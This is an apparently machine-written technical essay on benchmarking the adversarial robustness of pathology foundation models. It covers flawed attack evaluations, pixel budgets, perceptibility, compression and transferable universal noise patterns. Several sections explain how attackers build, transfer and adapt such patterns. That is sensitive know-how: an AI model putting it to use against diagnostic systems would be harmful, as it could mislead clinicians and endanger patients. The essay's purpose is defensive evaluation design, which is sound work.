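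Researchers were still using these checks in 2024, when *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* examined a defence called Sabre, which failed after a critic fixed one line of code. When asked why they had not tested random noise, Sabre's developers said they had considered only gradient-based, white-box attacks. That reply misunderstands the check, which reveals a faulty gradient attack when random noise succeeds where the attack fails.

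### When one step beats twenty

Liu and colleagues' results show this warning sign clearly. They altered one randomly chosen tile per slide, with a stated budget of four levels, and repeated each test four times. They compared one-step FGSM with three 20-step attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) is essentially PGD without a random start, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) adds a running average of earlier gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) balances how far the embedding moves against the size of the change to the tile. The table gives the accuracy drops, in percentage points, for PRISM, a slide-level model built on the Virchow encoder.

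| Task | FGSM | BIM | MIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, oestrogen receptor status | 26.17 | 20.07 | 13.97 | 6.69 |
| Kidney cancer subtype | 45.53 | 44.07 | 35.91 | 15.38 |
| Lung cancer subtype | 38.55 | 30.82 | 23.70 | 12.59 |
| Tumour in lymph nodes | 49.91 | 47.48 | 35.99 | 11.16 |
| Brain tumour type, 12 classes | 61.65 | 54.63 | 40.58 | 12.33 |
| Brain tumour, IDH mutation | 37.12 | 34.11 | 23.83 | 5.10 |

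FGSM, the simplest attack, did the most damage on every task. A sound iterative attack should not consistently lose to it, because a 20-step search could start with FGSM's step, keep that image and use the other 19 steps to try to improve on it. The gap on kidney cancer is small enough to be chance, since the standard deviations across repeats were 1.3 to 1.8 points. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because FGSM also beat BIM on all six tasks with TITAN. With CHIEF, a smaller slide-level model, FGSM beat BIM on two of six.

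The attacks maximised the movement of the slide embedding, but Liu and colleagues scored them by the errors of a separate classifier, which may ignore much of that movement. This could explain the accuracy gap between BIM and FGSM even if BIM's search worked. The search did work if BIM moved the embeddings farther than FGSM did, so any benchmark of embedding attacks should publish the distances as well as the accuracies.

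The attack's starting point is another candidate. Liu and colleagues use the squared distance between slide embeddings as their loss, and their FGSM formula takes the gradient of this loss at the clean tile, where it is zero. The attack clearly changed the tiles, so something outside the formula, such as a random start or rounding, must have determined the direction of the change. The paper doesn't give a starting point for BIM either, but its appendix labels the BIM results "PGD", a name that often implies a random start.

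The step size is also unclear, because Liu and colleagues set it to 1 without giving a unit. If they meant one level out of 255, each step is a quarter of the budget, which is sensible. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a step of 1 would span the whole brightness range, and BIM would move pixels from one edge of the budget to the other. C&W's results may be weak because its objective penalises large changes, and Liu and colleagues fixed the constant that balances this penalty against the attack's success at 1 for every model.

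Two other irregularities are reasons to treat the table with caution. The MIM results for a budget of four levels are identical to those for 16 levels in a separate experiment, for all three models and both tasks in that experiment. They match to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong. In the same experiment, CHIEF's accuracy on kidney cancer rises from 89.35% at eight levels to 93.30% at 16, then falls to 89.60% at 32, although a larger budget can't make the best attack weaker.

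None of this establishes a cause, but Liu and colleagues have released their code, so others could repeat the test with a specified random start and a step size in levels. The large drops are still good evidence of weakness, since the models did make those errors, but the small drops are much weaker evidence of robustness. CHIEF lost between 0.17 and 0.34 points on the breast cancer task, which could mean that it resists these attacks or that none of them searched well.

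### Two controls on UNI2-h

A single-step attack can greatly overestimate robustness. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the nine-class tissue task, UNI2-h kept 67.2% accuracy under FGSM but only 12.3% under their universal pattern. FGSM used the exact tile, its label and the classification head, while the universal attack used none of these. If both attacks had the same perturbation budget, an attacker with the tile could have added the universal pattern instead, so the model's worst-case accuracy must be well below 67.2%.

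The universal pattern took 1,800 updates (ten passes over 900 tiles in batches of five), while FGSM took one. The image-specific attack that reduced accuracy to zero is a closer comparison to FGSM because both used the same cross-entropy loss, but neither has a stated budget. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the image-specific attack's 100 steps of 0.01 could move a pixel across the whole brightness range. The comparison is strong evidence against relying on FGSM, but it doesn't measure how much the extra steps contributed.

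Wang and colleagues used random noise to control for the size of the change, and it hardly affected any of the encoders. Their noise was somewhat too weak, because they drew it uniformly from −20 to +20 levels, while many pixels in the universal pattern are at exactly −20 or +20. Uniform noise has only a third of the energy (the average squared change) of a pattern that uses the full budget everywhere. Shuffling the pixels of the universal pattern would be a fairer control, because it would keep their values and change only their arrangement. The noise had so little effect that a fairer control would probably not overturn the conclusion.

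### Checks for every submitted result

Benchmark organizers can ask for the following checks with each submission. Most adapt items from Carlini and colleagues, but the numerical thresholds are proposals. If an attack fails a check, the submitter should fix it and report the lower robust accuracy. For attacks on the embedding, the checks that compare steps, methods and budgets apply first to how far the embedding moves, because accuracy may not track that distance exactly.

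| Check | Required result |
|---|---|
| State the loss, step size in levels, number of steps, starting points and restarts | Another laboratory can repeat the attack |
| Inspect the first gradient of an embedding attack | It is clearly above rounding error, thanks to a random start or a different loss |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy falls by no more than one point |
| Run FGSM from the same starting points with the same budget | It does no better than the iterative attack |
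| Increase the budget in stages | Accuracy never rises |
| Allow changes of 128 levels, enough to turn any tile plain grey | Accuracy is no better than always guessing one class |
| Try 10,000 random patterns at the full budget on each of 100 tiles | They reveal no errors that the main attack missed |
| Run Square Attack and a transfer attack | They reveal few or no errors that the white-box attack missed |
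| Combine all attacks tile by tile | A tile counts as robust only if the model gets the clean version and every attacked version right |
| Save the attacked images as 8-bit files and test them again | They stay within the budget and still cause the reported errors |

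## How small a change must be to count as imperceptible

A published budget of 0.035 can mean a change of nine brightness levels out of 255 or only two, depending on where in the software the attacker adds the noise. Whether a person could see the change depends on the number of levels, so anyone building a benchmark has to convert every budget to levels before calling it imperceptible.

### Published budgets on one scale

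Liu and colleagues set a budget of 4 levels, and Wang and colleagues set one of 20. *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) attacks 23 encoders with budgets of 0.00025, 0.0015 and 0.035, and describes the input as a "normalized image". Multiplying these budgets by 255 converts them to levels if "normalized" only means that pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the changes are much smaller if the software has also applied each encoder's own normalisation.

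Normalisation turns a pixel value *x* in colour channel *c* into (*x*/255 − μ_c)/σ_c. The constants μ_c and σ_c are usually the mean and standard deviation of that colour in some large set of images. The mean cancels when we subtract the clean value from the attacked one, so a budget of ε after normalisation allows a change of

$$\Delta x_c = 255\,\sigma_c\,\varepsilon$$

levels. For blue, UNI2-h uses σ = 0.225, which gives 255 × 0.225 × 0.035 = 2.0 levels.

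| THUNDER's budget | Levels, if values run from 0 to 1 | Levels, if normalised with σ = 0.225 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 0.014 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.035 | 8.9 | 2.0 |

The right-hand column is probably correct, because MICS-Lab's software documentation, *Tile-level Histopathology image Understanding benchmark*, shows that each encoder loads with its own image transform, and such transforms normally end with normalisation. If so, the 20 levels that Wang and colleagues allow are about 1,400 times THUNDER's smallest budget.

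A reader can sometimes work out a missing unit from the attack's other settings. Wang and colleagues give a step size of about 0.000435 for their universal pattern. If the unit were levels, 1,800 steps would add up to less than one level, yet many pixels in the finished pattern sit at exactly +20 or −20. The step size must therefore be on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step is then 0.11 levels, so 1,800 steps could add up to 200 levels.

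### One ε, different pixel budgets

The table shows the formula's results for four encoders, calculated with the developers' published constants. MUSK is a pathology encoder trained on images and text, and CLIP is a general-purpose model that THUNDER includes for comparison.

| Encoder | σ for red, green, blue | Levels allowed at ε = 0.035 |
|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-1 | 0.212, 0.230, 0.178 | 1.9, 2.1, 1.6 |
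| UNI2-h | 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| CLIP | 0.269, 0.261, 0.276 | 2.4, 2.3, 2.5 |
| MUSK | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |

If THUNDER attacks the normalised values, MUSK faces changes more than twice as large as UNI2-h does. This larger budget may be part of the reason MUSK comes 22nd of 23 in the attack test. It can't fully explain the ranking, because Midnight, another pathology encoder, has the same normalisation constants and comes fourth.

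Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding their pattern to the tile before normalising it, so a change of 20 levels is the same size for every encoder. They also clip the result to the range 0 to 255, so a pale background pixel at 245 can rise by only 10 levels. Tiles of fat, which are mostly empty space, therefore receive a weaker attack than the budget suggests. An attack on normalised values needs equivalent limits, because for UNI2-h, any blue value above 2.64 after normalisation would be brighter than white, and no image file can store it.

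The simplest rule is to treat normalisation as the first layer of the encoder. The attacker then works in pixel intensity levels, and the gradient passes through the normalisation automatically.

### Rounding to whole levels

Saving a tile as an ordinary image file removes any change smaller than half a level. For the encoders above, two of THUNDER's three budgets fall below that limit on either reading. Marza and colleagues use one of these two, 0.0015, to rank the encoders, so their ranking measures sensitivity to changes that disappear when the tile is saved.

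Even above half a level, a budget that isn't set in whole levels can allow unequal changes to the color channels. At ε = 0.035, the exact limits for UNI2-h are 2.04 levels of red, 1.999 of green and 2.01 of blue. An attacker who must stay within these limits in a saved file can change red and blue by two levels but green by only one. For H-optimus-1, the same rule allows one level of red, two of green and one of blue. Setting budgets in whole levels avoids these differences.

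Tests below one level still have some practical relevance. In the made-up linear classifier from the first section, changing all 150,528 values by one level lowered the score by 15.05. Changing them all by 0.38 levels would lower it by 5.7. Changing 38% of them by one whole level would have the same effect, and those changes would survive rounding. Real encoders aren't linear, so researchers would have to test whether changing fewer values works as a substitute there too. If it does, a benchmark could create attacks weaker than "one level everywhere" by limiting the share of values that change, and every attacked image would still be a valid file.

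Rounding affects larger attacks less predictably. FGSM with a budget of four levels adds or subtracts exactly four, so rounding changes nothing. PGD from a random starting point usually ends on fractions of a level, and rounding then shifts each value by up to half a level in a direction the attacker didn't choose. This should usually weaken an attack of several levels only slightly.

However, when Liu and colleagues added random noise of up to one level to every tile after the attack, TITAN's accuracy at detecting tumours in lymph nodes rose from 42.79% to 98.49%, slightly above the 98.32% it scored on clean slides. Rounding errors are typically half the size of that noise, but saving the tiles might still undo an attack so easily disturbed. The benchmark should therefore save attacked tiles and run the encoder on the saved copies.

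### Compression and resizing

Many scanners store slides in JPEG format, which loses more than rounding does. JPEG separates brightness from colour, often halves the colour resolution, and divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. At quality 90 in the most widely used JPEG software, the brightness step is 3 for the flat pattern and 20 for the finest.

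Irregular noise that raises or lowers each pixel by *a* levels changes these strengths by about *a* on average, or less if the colours vary independently. Where the clean tile has almost no fine detail, a strength must change by 10 to round to anything but zero. JPEG therefore removes most four-level noise from the finest patterns but keeps it in the coarser ones, and it keeps most 20-level noise. JPEG can also amplify noise in places, because a small change near a rounding boundary can move the stored strength by a whole step.

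An attacker can plan for such losses. When Wang and colleagues blurred their attacked tiles before encoding them, accuracy largely recovered, which suggests that much of the pattern's effect came from fine detail. Accuracy fell sharply again when they recomputed the pattern with the blur included. The same approach should work against JPEG if the attacker knows the quality setting, so a benchmark that tests attacks on compressed slides should let the attacker account for compression when optimising the pattern.

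Resizing an image changes how many colour values an attacker can alter. In the THUNDER datasets with a fixed image size, that size ranges from 96 by 96 pixels to 1,536 by 2,048, while many encoders take 224 by 224 inputs. A 96 by 96 image holds 27,648 colour values, but enlarging it to 224 by 224 raises that to 150,528. An attacker who adds noise after the enlargement can therefore use detail that the original file could not contain.

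Shrinking a large image can weaken small changes to its pixels. If software reduces a 1,536-pixel side to 224 pixels and keeps the proportions, each new pixel combines about 47 old ones, and unrelated changes to those 47 largely cancel out. An attacker who knows the resizing method can change all 47 in the same direction and keep almost all of the effect. On one outside dataset, Wang and colleagues cropped the 256-pixel tiles to 224 pixels instead of resizing them, so that their adversarial pattern still fitted.

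Each result should therefore state where the noise enters:

| Where the noise enters | What can still alter it | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| The stored slide | Compression, cutting into tiles, resizing, rounding | The archive, or the connection to it |
| The 8-bit tile | Resizing, and rounding if the software resizes | The tile files, or the step that cuts them |
| The normalised tensor (the array of numbers that the encoder reads) | Nothing | The diagnostic software while it runs |

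Someone who controls the running software could simply change the diagnosis it displays. Noise in the tensor is therefore useful for studying an encoder's sensitivity but unrealistic as an attack. The 8-bit tile is the best standard entry point for comparing encoders, because it takes few resources to test and every encoder can start from the same file. Organisers can then repeat the test on stored slides for a smaller sample to see how much of the damage remains.

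### The evidence on what people can see

Claims that the noise is invisible rest mostly on example images. Marza and colleagues call tiles attacked at 0.035 indistinguishable from the originals. They show examples from four datasets and two encoders, and state that they ran no experiments with human subjects. Their claim is plausible if their budget amounts to about two levels. Liu and colleagues describe four levels as "generally considered imperceptible" but cite no test with readers.

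Wang and colleagues show clean and attacked tiles of three tissue types side by side and describe them as almost indistinguishable. But they report "clear visual perturbations" when they add the same pattern to tiles from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour slides. Pixel values could change by at most 20 levels in both cases, so such a limit doesn't by itself guarantee that a change is invisible.

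The two early pathology studies involved people, but neither establishes a threshold. Foote and colleagues asked their pathologist whether tiles contained tumour, not whether someone had altered them. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' single observer began to notice noise near ε = 0.1. That is 25.5 levels if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, but about 5.7 if they added the noise after normalisation with σ = 0.225. Wang and colleagues' budget is just below the level this observer noticed in the first case, and more than three times as high in the second.

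Visibility varies partly because the eye responds to relative differences in brightness. On a typical screen, brightness grows roughly as the pixel value to the power of 2.2, so lowering a pixel by 20 levels dims it by 17% if it starts at a pale 240, but by 47% if it starts at a dark 80. Changes are therefore easier to see in dark areas, but busy texture often offsets this. A dark, crowded cluster of nuclei can hide a change that would be obvious on an evenly stained region of the same brightness.

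A change can also be visible without looking suspicious. Wang and colleagues say their pattern contains small dark structures that resemble cell nuclei, which a pathologist might mistake for tissue. That would help an attacker avoid detection, but it could also undermine the benchmark. If there are enough false nuclei to change an expert's diagnosis, the original label is no longer right for the altered image, and a model that changes its answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

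A proper study with pathologists would have to test separately whether they can distinguish an altered tile from its original, whether they suspect tampering when they see the altered tile alone, and whether they change their diagnosis. Comparing the tile with its original is the strictest test of invisibility, especially if the screen alternates between the two in the same position so that differences flicker. Showing the altered tile alone is closer to hospital practice, where an attacker would not supply a clean copy. Only the diagnosis test shows whether the tiles' labels are still correct after the change.

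A small study can easily miss a visible change. Suppose a reader has to pick the altered tile in each of 20 pairs. The reader needs 15 correct answers for the probability of scoring that well by guessing to fall below 5%. A reader who picks correctly 60% of the time on average would reach 15 in only about one test in eight. With 200 pairs, the threshold is 113 correct answers, and the same reader would reach it about 86% of the time. The study should also include several pathologists, fix the screen and magnification, and cover pale, dark, smooth and busy tissue.

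### Budgets based on stain or perception

One alternative to a pixel limit is to restrict the apparent amount of stain. Stains absorb light, and the absorbance of a pixel with value *I*, against a white background of 255, is

$$D = -\log_{10}\left(\frac{I}{255}\right)$$

If pixel values are proportional to the light that passed through the tissue, absorbance is roughly proportional to the amount of stain. Software can therefore treat the red, green and blue absorbances of an H&E pixel as a mixture of two stains, haematoxylin and eosin. A stain budget limits how much an attacker may change the amount of each stain.

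Unlike a limit on pixel levels, this budget allows larger changes to bright pixels than to dark ones. A maximum increase of 0.04 in absorbance lets an attacker darken a background pixel from 240 to about 219, but a dark pixel only from 80 to about 73. The budget also rules out colours that no mixture of the two stains could produce, such as scattered green dots. This makes the altered tissue more plausible, but the change may still be visible, since a slide with slightly more eosin everywhere can look normal and still differ visibly from the original. Marza and colleagues already vary tiles in a stain-based colour space, but at random, to measure how far the embeddings move.

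Other measures are designed to predict what people notice. Colour-difference formulas rescale colours so that equal distances look about equally different, though they work best on large, uniform patches. The structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods. Learned measures use a neural network to estimate how alike two images look, but an attacker may be able to fool that network too. None of these measures has an agreed threshold for what a pathologist would notice in H&E tissue, so a limit based on one of them would still be arbitrary, and more complicated than a pixel limit.

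For now, a limit in levels is the better primary budget. Any laboratory can check it by subtracting two files, and an attack can enforce it exactly at every step. The benchmark should also report colour difference and structural similarity for the attacked images, which would help explain cases like the visible noise on the Cancer Genome Atlas tiles. A stain budget is a useful second test, particularly for attacks meant to look like ordinary staining to a pathologist.

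### Reporting a curve

Testing at only one budget can miss the most informative part of a model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested five budgets, from 4 to 64 levels, altering one tile per slide. The table gives accuracy (%) for two of their models.

| Model and task | No attack | 4 levels | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, tumour in lymph nodes | 95.30 | 58.81 | 58.14 | 59.31 | 56.04 | 56.80 |
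| TITAN, tumour in lymph nodes | 98.32 | 50.92 | 44.88 | 42.28 | 41.78 | 41.69 |
| PRISM, kidney cancer subtype | 89.95 | 66.41 | 58.42 | 54.04 | 50.26 | 51.29 |
| TITAN, kidney cancer subtype | 94.50 | 81.70 | 79.98 | 80.24 | 78.18 | 76.37 |

Most of the drop in performance occurred with a budget of four levels or less. PRISM lost 36.5 points on the lymph node task at four levels, and only two more when the budget was 16 times larger. The flat curves may partly reflect a weak attack or the limit of one tile per slide, but they still show that tests should start below four levels. Budgets of one and two levels would show how quickly the models fail, and the changes would also be harder to see.

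Wang and colleagues report that a larger budget increased the damage on all seven of their encoders but also made the pattern easier to notice. Their attacker knows nothing about the image and needs a larger budget than one who can compute noise for each tile. A useful range therefore has to include both very small and moderately large budgets.

A reasonable choice is to test every attacker at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels on 8-bit tiles, and to plot robust accuracy against the budget for each encoder. Laboratories that want to compare their results with Wang and colleagues' can add a budget of 20 levels. Using the same budgets for every attacker keeps the checks between attacks valid. If every encoder's robust accuracy is close to zero at 1 level, the organisers can distinguish them by letting the attacker change only 10%, 25% or 50% of the values by one level.

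The main comparison can use the results up to four levels until reader studies support a better cut-off. Organisers should state that this cut-off is a convention rather than a measured threshold. They should fix it before they see any results, because one model's lead over another can depend on the budget, as the vision transformer's did in Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' test.

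## One noise pattern tested on many models

If one noise pattern causes errors in many encoders, a benchmark can compute it once and add it to the same tiles for every encoder it tests. Wang and colleagues propose using their universal pattern this way. They built it on UNI2-h, and it also caused errors in every other model they tried. However, the damage depends partly on how closely a model resembles UNI2-h, so a single pattern gives some encoders an easier test than others.

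### Building the pattern

The pattern *p* has the same shape as a tile, 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The attack looks for a pattern that turns the embeddings of many tiles away from their clean directions at once. For a batch of *B* tiles and an encoder *f*, it minimises the average cosine similarity:

$$S(p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \cos\big(f(x_b),\; f(x_b + p \odot M)\big)$$

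*M* is a mask of zeros and ones that switches parts of the pattern off.

At each update, the software divides the pattern into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, the same grid that UNI2-h uses to divide a tile. It picks 130 squares at random and adds only those to the tiles. About half the pattern is missing each time, so the effect of one part can't depend on the exact noise in the rest.

The software then computes the gradient, which is how *S* changes with each value in the pattern, but leaves out part of it. A vision transformer describes each square partly by mixing in information from other squares, using attention weights that depend on the image. The attack treats those weights as constants, a technique called Pay No Attention. It therefore can't exploit how UNI2-h relates squares to one another and must corrupt the descriptions of the squares themselves.

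Finally, the software moves the pattern a small step and clips any value beyond 20 levels in either direction. Successive batches contain different tissue, so changes that help on most tiles add up and the rest tend to cancel.

With *N* = 900 tiles (100 from each tissue class), *L* = 10 passes and batches of *B* = 5, the search makes 1,800 updates. Wang and colleagues set the step size, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a factor θ:

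$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon\,\theta\,B}{255\,L\,N}$$

There are *LN*/*B* updates, so the steps add up to θ times the budget, or 200 levels at θ = 10. The mask hides each square in about half of the updates, which lowers the likely maximum to about 100 levels. That is still enough for a value to reach one limit, cross to the other and come back. Each update took about 0.43 seconds, so the whole search took 13 minutes.

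Wang and colleagues also tried larger searches of the same kind, using 1,800, 2,700 and all 100,000 training tiles, but found no significant improvement. If they kept ten passes and batches of five, the largest run made 200,000 updates, each much smaller than before.

The masking and the attention technique both reduce the pattern's damage to UNI2-h but increase its damage to the other encoders. Removing the masking alone gave the worst transfer. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing cosine similarity with cross-entropy, which requires a classification head. The resulting pattern was weaker overall and transferred noticeably worse.

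### Results on other encoders and tissues

The main test used 7,180 colorectal tiles from 50 patients who were not in the training set, CRC-100K. Each encoder had its own linear head, trained on clean tiles. The table also includes KimiaNet and CSCO, two convolutional pathology networks, on two outside datasets. LC25000 contains lung and colon tissue, and the tiles from the Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) cover six tumour types. Every row uses the noise pattern built on UNI2-h.

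| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (the source) | CRC-100K | 97.37 | 12.27 |
| Virchow2 | CRC-100K | 97.23 | 25.52 |
| Prov-GigaPath | CRC-100K | 96.42 | 48.69 |
| KimiaNet | LC25000 | 92.75 | 46.89 |
| KimiaNet | TCGA | 87.21 | 57.51 |
| CSCO | LC25000 | 83.14 | 20.01 |
| CSCO | TCGA | 51.03 | 11.59 |

The pattern also reduced the original Virchow's accuracy to 24.5% on the colorectal tiles, and it harmed three Bioptimus encoders: H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini (a smaller network trained to imitate H-optimus-0). By comparison, Virchow2 kept 70.5% accuracy under FGSM noise built on UNI2-h.

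After the attack, the embeddings bunch together instead of forming a separate cluster for each tissue. Smooth muscle resisted better than the other tissues across the encoders. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its even texture, which fine noise disrupts less. The heads may also tend to label damaged embeddings as smooth muscle, which would make smooth muscle tiles correct by default. However, UNI2-h's head spread its predictions over many wrong classes, which counts against this second explanation. A benchmark could settle this by publishing how often each class is mistaken for each other class.

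The pattern also worked on tissue unlike the tiles used to build it. On the TCGA tiles, the foundation models lost between 16.1 and 51.6 percentage points of accuracy. The lowest accuracy was about 22% on LC25000, which has five classes, and about 14% on GCHTID, a gastric cancer dataset with eight. Both figures are close to chance, but they may come from UNI2-h itself. If so, they show that the pattern transfers to new tissue, but not that it transfers to new tissue and a new encoder together.

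In their 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues reported a drop of about 20% on the TCGA tiles for all encoders, which is hard to reconcile with the later range. Benchmark developers should publish the exact noise pattern, tiles and heads so that others can find the cause of such differences.

The pattern has a visible grid that follows the 14-pixel squares, but it also transfers to KimiaNet and CSCO, convolutional models that don't divide images that way, so the grid can't fully explain the transfer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern's nucleus-like marks also matter, because every pathology model learns to rely on nuclei.

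That explanation is plausible, but the evidence from KimiaNet and CSCO is incomplete. Wang and colleagues describe their random-noise control only for foundation models. In tests by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, convolutional networks were much more sensitive to tiny changes than the transformer was. Testing a shuffled version of the pattern would show how much of the damage to KimiaNet and CSCO depends on the arrangement of the noise.

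### Bias from the choice of source

Prov-GigaPath kept almost twice as much accuracy as Virchow2. It may be more robust, or it may only be less like UNI2-h.

Research on ordinary photographs suggests that how well an attack transfers between two networks depends heavily on how similar they are. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) built attacks on 69 image classifiers and measured how often an image that fooled one also fooled another. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, was the design feature that best predicted the result. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as other basic components, such as activation functions. The paper also grouped the networks by how well attacks transferred between them, and a vision transformer that divides images into 16-pixel squares fell into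 a different group from one that uses 32-pixel squares.

Many pathology encoders share these features. *CellPath-Bench* (2026), a comparison of 30 foundation models, lists UNI2, Virchow2 and both H-optimus models as transformers with 14-pixel squares, all trained with DINOv2. It lists CONCH with 16-pixel squares and a different training method. CONCH kept 78.9% accuracy under the UNI2-h pattern, more than Virchow2 or Prov-GigaPath. This could be because the test favours models unlike UNI2-h or because CONCH is more robust, and results from one pattern aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

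Comparing clean embeddings doesn't solve the problem. Mishra and Lotter (2025), in *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested whether pairs of tiles that are far apart in one encoder's embeddings are also far apart in another's. Among six pathology models, UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath agreed most, with a rank correlation of 0.555. UNI2 agreed least with Virchow2. If this similarity predicted transfer, the UNI2-h pattern should have hurt Prov-GigaPath more than Virchow2, but it hurt Virchow2 more. Two targets are too few to rule out a link, but they are enough to show that organisers shouldn't use this similarity to adjust transfer scores.

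Image preparation may account for part of the gap. Xu and colleagues' published loading code for Prov-GigaPath enlarges each tile to 256 pixels, and *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the slide-level model of that name, lists Prov-GigaPath's final input as 224 pixels. If Wang and colleagues applied the same enlargement and then cropped the centre, the crop removed 23% of the pattern's pixels. The enlargement would also have turned the pattern's 14-pixel squares into 16-pixel ones, which may or may not line up with the squares the encoder uses. If they applied only the colour normalisation, the pattern was neither enlarged nor cropped. A benchmark should therefore state the full preparation for every encoder and take the size of the squares from each model's released configuration.

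### Source pools and step size

An attacker can make the pattern less dependent on any one encoder by building it on several. Wang and colleagues tried this with pools drawn from their seven encoders, switching to a randomly chosen member every eight updates. Encoders in the pool still lost much more accuracy than those outside it. Larger pools spread the damage more broadly and evenly across outside encoders, but reduced the damage to each member.

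Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on pool members to conflicting gradients, since a change that harms one encoder may not harm another. But they did not rule out a simpler cause, which is that each encoder guides fewer updates in a larger pool. They used the same step schedule for every pool, so with all seven encoders, each one guided only about 257 of the 1,800 updates. Benchmark designers who use a pool should give each member as many updates as it would get alone before concluding that the gradients conflict.

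It also has to keep the target out of the pool of models used to build the attack. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven general-purpose image networks on four medical datasets, including colorectal tiles. Attacks built on one network made another network misclassify about 81% of images, while an attack that combined several sources reached 92.3%. However, the combined attack used every source network of the same type, convolutional or transformer, and the targets came from the same set. The higher figure therefore seems to include errors by networks that were used to build the attack.

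A more basic problem is that Curl and colleagues did not train the networks on the medical labels, so many answers would have been wrong without any attack. ResNet50 was wrong on 72.0–73.5% of images and Inception-v3 on 81.2–82.4%, whichever other convolutional network supplied the noise. Error rates would vary this little if most errors came from the target network rather than the attack. A transfer table is hard to interpret unless it gives each target's clean accuracy.

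An encoder outside the pool may still be closely related to one inside it. Wang and colleagues' seven encoders come from only four developers, with three from Bioptimus and two in the Virchow series. Eight of the 42 possible pairings of a source with a different target are between models from the same developer. To test transfer to an unfamiliar model, organisers should remove the target's whole family from the pool.

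The step size raises a similar issue. For their main results, Wang and colleagues used θ = 10, the value at which damage to the other six encoders peaked. If they chose it because of that peak, the six encoders weren't entirely unseen, because their test scores influenced the attack's settings even though the attack never used their weights. The attack might then transfer slightly less well to an eighth encoder. Organisers can avoid this by choosing settings on one group of encoders and reporting results on another.

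### Strengths and weaknesses of a fixed pattern

Testing with a fixed pattern takes very little compute. The benchmark adds the pattern to each tile and runs the encoder once, so 7,180 tiles need 7,180 ordinary predictions. An image-specific attack with 100 steps would need 718,000 gradient calculations. The test is also easy to repeat. If organisers round the pattern to whole-number pixel values and publish it as a file, every laboratory can create identical attacked tiles without having to match random starts or hidden settings.

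Organisers can also test a product whose weights are secret, because they only need to submit altered images and read the outputs. Wang and colleagues conclude that attackers could compromise proprietary diagnostic systems in the same way, but they tested only models with public weights, treating the weights as unknown. A commercial product may use a retrained encoder, correct the stain or divide the slide image differently, any of which could weaken the noise pattern's effect.

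The result is only an upper limit on robustness. Prov-GigaPath's 48.69% accuracy shows that noise of up to 20 levels can make it misclassify at least half of the tiles, but a pattern built on Prov-GigaPath itself would probably lower its accuracy further. In Wang and colleagues' tests, every encoder lost substantial accuracy when attacked with the pattern built on it.

Publishing the pattern makes the test easy to defeat. A developer could train the encoder on tiles that contain it, or subtract it from every incoming tile. Blurring removes much of its effect, and a small network can learn to detect it. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that training on attacked images requires precise knowledge of the type of attack, which developers have once the pattern is public. Wang and colleagues recommend using their patterns to "vaccinate" models during training. This may improve the models, but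 a high score on the same pattern afterwards could mean only that the model has learned to ignore it.

The pattern won't stay secret for long once others receive attacked tiles. Anyone who has the clean original of a tile can subtract it from the attacked version to recover the pattern. Even without the originals, a company could average the tiles it receives, because the tissue varies from tile to tile while the pattern stays in the same place. If pixel values typically vary by 50 levels, averaging 7,180 tiles reduces that variation to about 0.6 levels, so a 20-level pattern stands out. Organisers should therefore run models on their own computers where they can, and stop using a pattern for scoring once an outside company has processed tiles containing it.

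### Held-out patterns and a full transfer table

Organisers can replace patterns regularly because making new ones takes little computing time. A held-out set should vary the source encoders, the tissue, the step size and the loss, because patterns that differ only in their random masks may be so alike that training against one protects against the rest. It should also include several random seeds for each setting. Three seeds, five budgets and seven sources would require 105 patterns, which would take about 23 hours to make on one desktop graphics card if every encoder took as long as UNI2-h. Organisers should build a new pattern for each budget, since shrinking a 20-level pattern to four levels may not give the most damaging four-level pattern.

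*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that researchers are still looking for consistent, fair ways to compare transfer. Publishing the whole source-by-target table helps, but organisers also have to decide how to read it. In the made-up example below, encoders A and B have similar designs and C is different. All three are equally fragile when each is tested with noise built on itself. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

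| Pattern built on | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 25 | 60 |
| B | 25 | 12 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 12 |

A benchmark that used only the pattern from A would rank C far ahead. Averaging over all three patterns but leaving out each encoder's own would still be biased toward C, with 60% for C and 42.5% for A and B, because none of the other source encoders is related to C. Including each encoder's own pattern still leaves C ahead, by 44% to 32%. The lowest figure in each column is 12%, which correctly shows that the three are equally fragile.

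For encoders with public weights, organisers should therefore rank by the worst result in the column, including the encoder's own pattern. If those results are all close to chance at 20 levels, organisers can use smaller budgets to separate the encoders. Combining the patterns tile by tile, as with other attacks, is stricter. Two patterns that each leave 50% accuracy could together leave anything from 0% to 50%, depending on whether they cause errors on the same tiles, so organisers should publish the result for each tile.

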